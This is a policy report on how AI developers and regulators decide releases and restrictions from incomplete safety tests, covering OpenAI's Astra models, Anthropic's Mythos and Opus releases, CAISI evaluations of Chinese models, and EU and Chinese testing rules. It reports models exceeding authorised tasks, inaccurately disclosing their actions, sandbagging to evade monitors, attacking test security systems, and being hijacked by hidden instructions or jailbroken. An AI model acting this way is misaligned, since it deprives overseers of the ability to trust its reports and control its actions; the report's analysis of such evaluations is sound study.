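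*Behold Mythos!* describes how, two months later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and released Claude Fable 5 for general use with extra safeguards. The general release therefore depended heavily on those safeguards. Within days, a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 led the government to impose export controls.

### GPT-6 Astra and a danger that OpenAI could not rule out

OpenAI's policy has a Critical level for hacking as well as for biology. A model reaches the hacking level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that preliminary tests could not rule out this level for Astra. The company paused internal work on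 Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

OpenAI still needed tests that could settle whether Astra had the ability. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attack code for known vulnerabilities, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it built working attacks on both. Success at tasks this close to the harm is strong evidence of danger.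 On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model had reached the Critical level.

The release then depended on the safeguards. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol, so filters and monitoring have to catch the rest. OpenAI also set traps in which a model could attack the surrounding security system instead of solving its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. *Path to Astra* doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on how often Astra would attempt such an attack.

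OpenAI began the release on 3 September by giving access to a limited set of organisations, and planned to add paying users and outside software developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got the most advanced hacking functions. OpenAI warned that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks that did not appear to involve cybersecurity.

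On the day of release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed a weakness in the monitoring. Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in a test without being detected. OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. Even so, a low score from such a model is weaker evidence that it lacks an ability, unless testers have another way to check that it was trying.

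Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, after the release, the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out simulated supply-chain attacks without authorisation. Such attacks reach a target through software it relies on. The two models had ranked the other way round in OpenAI's traps. Both results may be correct, since the scenarios differed, but Astra's restraint in the traps did not carry over to the institute's simulation. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) added a note to Astra's system card saying that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and published the model's results on the new versions.

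### GPT-6.1 Astra and the decision to withhold

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because tests had found unwanted behaviour. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It performed worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original press account did not identify these evaluations, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how serious the failures were.

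According to Mint, the model was less prone to "laziness" when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A developer that tested only whether the model finished difficult tasks would have seen an improvement. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work.

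| Model | Main tests | Missing or uncertain evidence | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Ability, misuse, expert impressions, small user trial | No release test for sycophancy | Full release despite some experts' doubts | Rollback began within days; OpenAI added sycophancy tests |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hacking, weapons, AI research, alignment | Substantial uncertainty about novel weapons; less confidence about AI research | Access for selected partners, for cybersecurity only | General release of Fable 5 with extra safeguards in June |
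| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | Hacking, jailbreaks, unauthorised actions | At first, whether it had reached the Critical level; later, how reliably monitors could catch it | Partial pause, then staged release with limited hacking functions | UK testers found more unauthorised simulated attacks than with Sol |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception, staying within authorised tasks | Press accounts did not name the two evaluations with worse results | No October release | OpenAI continued work on safety and alignment |

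The GPT-4o decision is the only one of the three in which the developer ignored a gap. In the other two, testers had found the danger (Mythos Preview's hacking ability and GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour), so those decisions are little evidence of what a developer does when a test is missing.

### Opus 5.5 and the comparison with an earlier model

Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5.5 is an example of a developer reasoning from incomplete evidence about weapons. The company treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel ones.

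Anthropic reached the second conclusion largely by comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1. It had already decided that Mythos 5.1 lacked CB-2 capabilities, partly because of weaknesses that limited how far the model could replace scarce human experts. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and had not improved on several of those weaknesses, so Anthropic inferred that it was also below the threshold.

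Checking for particular weaknesses makes this argument stronger than a comparison of average scores, because a model could improve at answering biology questions and still be unable to guide a difficult project. But any mistake in the judgement about Mythos 5.1 carries over to Opus 5.5, on top of any doubt about the comparison itself. The weaknesses also have to matter to an attacker, who might have a human expert to make up for them.

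Anthropic had used similar reasoning for the previous model, Claude Opus 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi accepted it, provided that the model's lower price and higher speed did not change the conclusion. A cheaper model lets an attacker make more attempts for the same money, so two models with equal scores could still differ in risk.

The CB-1 assumption provides some protection if the CB-2 conclusion is wrong. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The safeguards probably also block some requests that would help someone develop a novel weapon.

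### Time pressure and discretion

More testing would fill some of these gaps, but outside testers often get little time. In July 2026 Axios reported that some had only days to study a model, down from weeks previously. NPR quotes Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, who puts the usual notice before a public release at 10 to 14 days. Outside testers also often share a single connection to the model and reach its usage limit before they can finish a large evaluation.

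Good tests have also become expensive. EquiStamp, an AI evaluation company, received a request for a harder hacking benchmark based on serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing. An AI developer suggested having its model search the open internet for new flaws instead, which could have exposed other people's systems to the test.

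Short evaluations can still be useful if readers know their limits. METR called its ten-day evaluation of Opus 5.5 preliminary, limited it to AI research, and did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's system card describes the external test findings as consistent with the company's own conclusion about AI research, which is a weaker claim than saying an outsider confirmed it. METR also disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

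Company policies leave much of the decision to judgement. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Most policies described major steps, such as a pause, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and did not make clear who had the final say. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept.

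The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding for a young industry, but a company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54 per cent. Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, not the quality of decisions, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Discretion can also lead a developer to be more cautious than its policy requires, as with Mythos Preview. But when a policy allows discretion, outsiders can't use it to predict whether the developer will delay a release when a test is missing.

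### Learning from use and avoiding irreversible harm

Delaying a release has drawbacks beyond lost sales. If a developer restricts a model that is good at finding software flaws, many defenders have to work without it. Competitors may also keep developing their own models. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

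Releasing a model also produces evidence that laboratory tests may never produce. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o episode that its evaluations would not catch everything and that real use helps to reveal subtle problems, such as changes in tone. This is a good argument for a staged release when the harm appears quickly, affects few people at first and stops when the developer withdraws the model, but not for giving an untested update to everyone at once. If an update went to 500 million weekly users and seriously harmed one in a million each week, it would harm about 500 people in the first week. Giving it to only 1 per cent of users would reduce that number to about five.

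Withdrawing a model cannot undo every harm. Someone who has already obtained a working recipe for a biological weapon from it will still have the recipe. Stelling and colleagues point out that aviation and other dangerous industries improved gradually by learning from accidents, and that AI developers would not have that opportunity if the harms were irreversible or global. For such harms, a precautionary assumption or a refusal to release is easier to justify than a plan to monitor the model and react.

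A developer cannot roll back a model after publishing its weights. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this reason in 2025 when he postponed a downloadable model for more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. The developer of such a model therefore has to finish testing before publication, while an online service could spread the same testing over several stages.

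## Restricting or penalising a system on partial evidence

An incomplete set of tests can be enough to restrict a product even when it is far from enough to release it. Suppose an inspector types 37 × 43 into a calculator and gets 1,581 instead of 1,591, and a second calculator from the same batch gives the same wrong answer. She hasn't tested division or how the calculator performs on weak batteries, but she can already bar it from hospital pharmacies, because no result from those tests would make the multiplication right.

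This reasoning supports a restriction aimed at the failure she found. A single wrong answer doesn't establish broader conclusions that officials often want to draw, such as that the failure is common, that the product is worse than its rivals, that it has hurt somebody or that its maker deserves a fine.

### What the further claims need

A tester who claims that a failure is common needs to report its rate, the number of trials and how the trials were chosen. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) illustrates how little can be learned about frequency from a single event. The two government institutes had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network ten times, and it completed the attack once. The model can therefore do it, at least against a network with no active defenders, but the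 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 0.3 to 45 per cent.

To claim that one product is worse than another, a tester has to run the same tests on both under the same conditions. Suppose calculator A gets two of 520 sums wrong and calculator B gets one wrong. If they were equally reliable, A would make at least two of the three errors half the time. If A made nine errors and B one, equally reliable calculators would produce a split at least that bad for A only about once in 93 times, so the tester could reasonably call A worse.

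A claim about harm needs a causal link. In the invented hacking example, non-experts solved 10 of 100 challenges without the model and 15 with it. If the model never caused anyone to fail who would have succeeded alone, it was responsible for five of the 15 successes, so blaming it for any particular success would be right only a third of the time. English and American civil courts usually ask whether something was more likely than not the cause. To meet that standard, the model would have to more than double the success rate.

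Whether a restriction is proportionate depends on how much harm it would prevent, how much it would burden legitimate users, and whether a narrower step would be enough. It also depends on what those users would do instead, because barring a model protects nobody if its users switch to one with weaker safeguards.

An authority that restricted every model with a reproducible failure would have to restrict all models. Even GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests in OpenAI's tests. The authority therefore needs to decide how frequent or severe a failure must be to justify a restriction. One failure may be enough if the answer could enable a mass killing, but not if it is only rude.

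Deciding whether to lift a restriction raises the same problem as deciding whether to release a system. The US government lifted its controls on Claude Fable 5 because of a filter that was good evidence about the one reported jailbreak but much weaker evidence about other ways past the safeguards.

### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published a comparison of Chinese and American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other agencies.

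The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. GPT-5-mini cost 35 per cent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data an agent reads. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

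The jailbreak result is strong evidence of a difference, even though the release doesn't give the number of requests. Even with only 50 requests on each side, the 95 per cent intervals would be far apart, at roughly 83 to 99 per cent and 2 to 19 per cent. The hijacking ratio is harder to use because the release omits the two underlying rates. A ratio of 12 could mean 60 per cent against 5 per cent, or 0.6 per cent against 0.05 per cent. A company that wants to let an agent read its email would treat those cases very differently.

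It is unclear from the release whether CAISI tested downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models or DeepSeek's own online service. Results for one may not hold for the other, because the service could have extra filters. The release reports no trial of whether the models help novices build weapons, and no case in which a hijacked agent harmed a real user. It also includes no models from other countries, so it does not show how DeepSeek compares with a European competitor, for example.

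Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, concluded from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek models that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". This covers all foreign AI, but CAISI had tested three models from one company. He also treated DeepSeek's weaker performance as part of the danger, although weaker hacking ability makes a model less useful to hackers. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a supporter who made the narrower claim that the evaluation confirmed long-standing warnings that Chinese models are easier to subvert. The hijacking and jailbreak results support that claim for the models tested.

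### Later tests of Chinese models

CAISI has since evaluated several newer Chinese models, but none of the later publications covers everything in the first.

| Models | Published | Capability | Cost | Hijacking | Safeguards | Party narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | reported | reported | reported | reported | reported |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | reported | none | none | none | reported |
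| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | reported | reported | none | none | none |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | reported | none | reported | reported | none |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | hacking only | none | none | hacking only | none |

Some of the 2025 findings no longer hold for newer models. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. It ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

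CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models, while the company's own figures implied about two months. DeepSeek had chosen which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI had committed to its list in advance and included two benchmarks that were not public. Committing in advance matters just as much when a government wants to restrict a model, since an official could otherwise run 20 tests and publish only the three that the model failed.

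Hijacking results have changed too. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports tests of 31 publicly known attacks on a model from Z.ai, another Chinese developer. For each task, testers chose the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios and measured it on a separate set. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system designed attacks specifically for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models (models whose weights the developer has published), but not as long as the closed American ones. A general claim that Chinese models are easy to hijack, based on the 2025 finding, would therefore be wrong about at least GLM-5.2.

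The safeguard results depended on the kind of request. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But when CAISI asked it to build working attacks as an agent, without stating a malicious purpose, it did not refuse in any of ten tasks. A suite with only openly malicious requests would have made the model's safeguards look quite good.

In these comparisons, the American models had their developers' filters switched on and the Chinese models had no added filters. CAISI chose these settings because they match what the public gets from the American services and what a company gets when it runs a downloaded Chinese model. The comparison is fair for those two uses, but it cannot separate the effect of the models' training from the effect of the filters. Users who run a downloaded model can also remove its refusals, so the tests understate how easily a determined person could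 misuse it.

The language of a test can also change the verdict. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on politically sensitive questions, the model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared a week after the model's release and covered only hacking. The institutes called it preliminary and noted that they estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit on those tasks, while the strongest models did so on about 20, a gap too large to be due to chance. Small gaps deserve less weight, because CAISI's two July publications give different scores for GLM-5.2 on this benchmark, 21.4 and 24 per cent.

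The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposes an even faster schedule, in which the Commerce Department would publish a national-security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). Three days may be enough to find and reproduce a serious jailbreak, but it is probably too short for a careful comparison with other models, which often takes independent evaluators 20 business days.

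### Bans that did not rest on a test suite

In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order that removes DeepSeek products from civilian federal agencies' computer systems. The order does not stop private businesses or individuals from using them, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* reports that the Pentagon's network agency began blocking DeepSeek in January 2025, eight months before CAISI published its evaluation.

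The reported grounds for the order are mostly about data. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) lists DeepSeek's servers in China, Chinese laws that give the government access to them, the personal information the company collects and the risk that officials will enter sensitive material. An agency doesn't need a benchmark to identify these concerns, and it can reasonably refuse to send its data to a foreign jurisdiction however well the model answers questions.

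The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek models. A copy that runs entirely on American servers need not send prompts to China, so the argument about data is much weaker there. The department added that the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research it cited had found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. CAISI's hijacking results would have been more relevant evidence for this part of the ban, at least for the versions CAISI tested.

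CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of the privacy concerns could also apply to American models. The order leaves room for correction. Agencies can request exceptions, and the department will review the ban every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

In November 2026 the chairmen of two congressional committees proposed banning all Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Their report, by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues that Chinese models may differ from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. Ordinary evaluations can also miss dangers in American models, so this argument alone doesn't justify restricting only Chinese ones. The chairmen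 also cite the Chinese state's influence over developers as a reason to expect more hidden problems in Chinese models.

The committees also cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete software exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. They were therefore warning about Chinese models partly because of their strength, whereas Lutnick had cited their weakness. Both warnings can be right, since a model can endanger its users by being easy to hijack and endanger everyone else by being good at hacking, but evidence of one risk is not evidence of the other.

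In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after users had produced sexualised images of real people without their consent. The restrictions rested on images that were themselves the harm, so nobody needed a test suite to show that the failure existed. But the images in circulation were poor evidence of how often it occurred, since people share the most shocking ones and keep others private. A regulator choosing between blocking the whole chatbot and disabling its image functions would want to know how much of the harm each step would stop.

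### How European enforcement works

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission investigate, restrict and fine developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can begin by asking a developer for documents. *Article 92* of the Act lets the Commission's AI Office test the model itself if those documents are insufficient to judge whether the developer has met its obligations. The office can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A systemic risk is roughly one that comes from the most capable models and could affect the EU as a whole. Before testing, the office can discuss the developer's internal tests and safeguards with the company.

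The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request anything from ordinary API access to the model's weights and the machines that host it, including whatever access the provider's own staff have. The Commission can also require the provider to turn off logging of the tests, which makes it harder for the provider to train the model on them. If outside experts run the tests, the Commission must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

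Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can ask a provider to meet its obligations, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for risk reduction if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. This standard is lower than proof that the model has caused harm, and one severe, reproducible failure in an incomplete set of tests could meet it. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

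Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the fine must be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement.

The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine. Under Article 7 of the regulation, the provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, with up to 50 pages of argument plus annexes of evidence. Article 8 gives the provider the documents mentioned in the findings. Outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the remaining file under confidentiality terms. In a case based on tests, those experts could check the prompts, the scoring and the number of trials. But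 the right of access excludes the Commission's internal documents, and the two sides could dispute whether these include the raw test records.

In urgent cases the Commission can act much earlier. Article 5(3) lets it keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also find an infringement, but only prima facie, meaning that on first examination the provider appears to have broken the Act. A missing test could count as the apparent infringement if the Act required that test, but the Commission would still need some evidence of a serious and urgent risk. One severe failure combined with a gap in the provider's own testing might satisfy both conditions.

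The hearing and file access in Articles 7 and 8 apply to preliminary findings before a fine, not to this interim ban. A provider could still demand a hearing, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a general right to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure against them. The provider might also argue that the Act authorised the Commission to write procedural rules but not to create a power to ban models. Both arguments matter more because Article 5(3) sets no maximum length for a ban.

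### Penalties for danger, missing tests and refused access

The Commission can fine a provider for a dangerous model, for failing to run tests or for refusing to give access, and each case requires different evidence.

| Reason for the fine | What the Commission has to show | Use of test results |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model | The provider broke a duty to control the risk, or ignored a measure under Article 93 | Help to show that the risk existed, but not that the provider was negligent |
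| Missing tests | The Act required the tests, and the provider did not run them adequately | Not needed; the provider's own records are the main evidence |
| Refused access | The Commission made a valid request, and the provider did not comply | Not needed |

Article 101 does not authorise fines simply for having a dangerous model. A provider that tested carefully but missed a rare failure may have to withdraw its model even though it has done nothing to deserve a penalty.

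Penalties for refusing access keep the other powers effective, because a provider could otherwise avoid a finding by withholding the evidence. But the maximum penalty is the same in all three cases, so a provider that expected very bad test results might prefer to pay the penalty for refusing. The Commission could still test the public version of the model and order an interim ban based on the results.

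All these powers are new. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, the evaluation power applies from 2 August 2026. The power to fine applies from the same date, and the implementing regulation took effect eight days later. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By late 2026, the EU's courts had not had time to decide how much evidence a prima facie finding requires. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement ends, or later if it has begun investigating within that time, so a developer that skips a required test in 2026 could still be fined for it in the 2030s.

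## Testing duties in AI law

A regulator can fine a company for a missing test only if some rule required that test. By late 2026, such rules took three main forms. The European Union's code of practice sets out a procedure for developers to determine what to test. Chinese standards specify a list of risks, a minimum number of questions and a pass mark. California requires large developers to publish their own plans and follow them.

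If AI testing laws applied to calculators, European-style rules would require the maker to consider how a wrong answer could hurt somebody and to test for that using the best known methods. Chinese-style rules would require it to test the calculator on 1,000 problems drawn from a bank that includes every operation, with at least 900 answered correctly. Californian-style rules would require it to publish a test plan, and skipping division would be a breach only if the plan included division.

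### How the European code finds the risks

In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out safety duties for companies whose models pose systemic risk. The European Commission released the code in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as voluntary and a minimum standard of practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk rules.

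A company that signs the code agrees to complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the European market. It also runs lighter tests during development, at points it chooses in advance, and these tests don't have to meet the standards for the full assessment.

The assessment begins with a list of risks (Measure 2.1). Every provider has to include four:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials
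- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The provider must also look for other systemic risks. It lists possible risks under five broad headings, such as public health and fundamental rights, using what it knows about similar models, past incidents and warnings from the EU's AI Office. It then decides which of these risks are systemic.

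The code requires the provider to search for risks beyond the four compulsory ones. This search can identify risks that nobody had listed, which test results can't reveal. No rule can guarantee that the search finds every risk. A provider that searches carefully has followed the procedure even if it misses a risk, but one that only lists the four compulsory risks has not.

To help providers identify risks, the code lists possible sources, including 14 capabilities and ten propensities (Prandi et al.'s *Bench-2-CoP* counted one fewer of each). Providers have to consider these sources, but the code doesn't require a separate test for each, so a provider doesn't automatically breach it if its benchmarks leave one out.

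For each risk on its list, the provider then writes scenarios (Measure 2.2). The code calls for an "appropriate" number and level of detail, so a provider could comply with three hacking scenarios or with 30. These scenarios determine which attackers the testers have to imitate.

### How much testing the code requires

The provider must run at least state-of-the-art evaluations for every systemic risk it has identified (Measure 3.2). The code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the best practice that providers of such models already accept. A test that satisfied the code in 2025 may therefore fall short in 2027. The provider can choose among question sets, red-teaming, human uplift trials, simulations and other methods, but must include some open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour instead of working through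 a fixed list.

The code sets standards of quality in Appendix 3 but no minimum number of questions, trials or scenarios. Results must be accurate for the test setting (internal validity), be a usable guide to behaviour outside it (external validity), and be reproducible by other researchers. A provider can show internal validity with, for example, a large enough sample and a calculation of statistical power. It can support external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from real use.

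Suppose a provider runs 520 prompts without a failure and claims to have ruled out a harm rate of one in a thousand. The provider would meet a quota of 500 prompts. But under the European code, the AI Office could object that a model with that harm rate would pass the same test 59 per cent of the time.

Testers must also draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could. Tests must match the expected use, so testing in a plain chat window isn't enough if customers will run the model as an agent with tools. The code also tells providers to reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms.

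Evaluators need adequate time, and the code gives at least 20 business days as an example that suits most risks and methods. SecureBio had four business days for its work on GPT-6 Astra. A period that short would not automatically breach the code, because the 20-day figure is only indicative, but a provider would need a good reason for it.

Providers must normally bring in independent outside evaluators as well, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or the provider searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the provider must explain this to the AI Office and account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The missing evaluation is then a declared gap, meaning one that the developer names, explains and allows for in its decision.

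### Deciding and reporting under the code

The provider decides whether the risks are acceptable by comparing them with tiers it has defined itself (Measure 4.1). For the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The provider must also leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that attackers get around. It may proceed only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable (Measure 4.2). Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and assess it again.

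Companies can reach different decisions from the same evidence, because the code sets no figure for acceptable risk. One company might accept a model that gives a novice slight help at most, while another might accept one that gives an expert substantial help. Each has to justify its limit, but neither limit automatically blocks release when a test is missing.

The provider then explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify the release and name the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. Under Measure 7.3, it must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, along with the scoring and elicitation methods. This makes it harder for a company to report only its most favorable results.

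The provider must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can reveal a gross scoring error but will often miss a moderate one. If the scoring was wrong for one answer in ten, five random samples would have a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>) of including a wrongly scored answer.

The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release. The provider sends it by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim report and the office considers it to be acting in good faith. Users may therefore have the model before any official has read the test results. The office's main leverage is its power to test or restrict the model and fine the provider after release.

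After release, the provider must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, which gives them a chance to find what the provider missed. The provider can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Models similarly safe to an earlier one are also exempt from this access requirement. Providers also keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years, which would help an authority investigate a missing test long after the release.

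### What following the code proves

Under Article 55(2) of the AI Act, providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard is available. Only such a standard brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities assume a company has complied with the law, although commentators sometimes credit companies that follow the code with it too. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office could therefore accept that a provider had followed every measure and still find a breach of the Act.

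A provider that doesn't sign the Code of Practice can demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act by other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 55(1) of the Act still requires it to evaluate every model with systemic risk, including through adversarial testing.

An omitted test can therefore be a breach in itself. The clearest case would be a provider that ran no evaluation for one of the four compulsory risks. If a provider tested its model's hacking ability but left out one kind of attack, the AI Office would have to argue that the state of the art required that test. Experts could reasonably disagree about that, and the provider would know more about its model than the office did.

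### China's question quotas

China's standards leave much less to the developer. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, released the first version of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) in February 2024. It applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China and have to file their services with the authorities. Its successor, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and other companies subject to such standards helped to draft the new version.

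Both versions list the same 31 types of risk in five groups. The developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each type.

| Group of risks | Types | Minimum questions per type | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values", such as subversion, terrorism or pornography | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination, such as by ethnicity, sex or age | 9 | 50 | 450 |
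| Commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy or reputation | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130, so the developer can distribute the other 870 questions as it likes. It should update the bank at least once a month.

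Testers then draw at least 1,000 questions at random and check the model's answers for the 31 risks. At least 90 per cent of the answers must contain none of them. The 2024 version requires three samples, one checked by hand, one with keywords and one with a classification model (a program trained to sort text into categories). The 2025 version describes one manual check and one that uses technical means such as keywords and classification models.

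A model could pass this test by refusing to answer anything, so the standards also require a test of refusals. The developer writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's history, culture and political system, and about gender, age and health. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each set. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first sample and no more than 5 per cent of the second.

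The 2025 version adds that the bank should cover every language the service supports and every kind of output, such as text, images, audio and video. This addresses the empty Hindi column in the earlier coverage table, but a service with two languages and four kinds of output has 2 × 4 × 31 = 248 combinations, so 2,000 questions allow only about eight for each.

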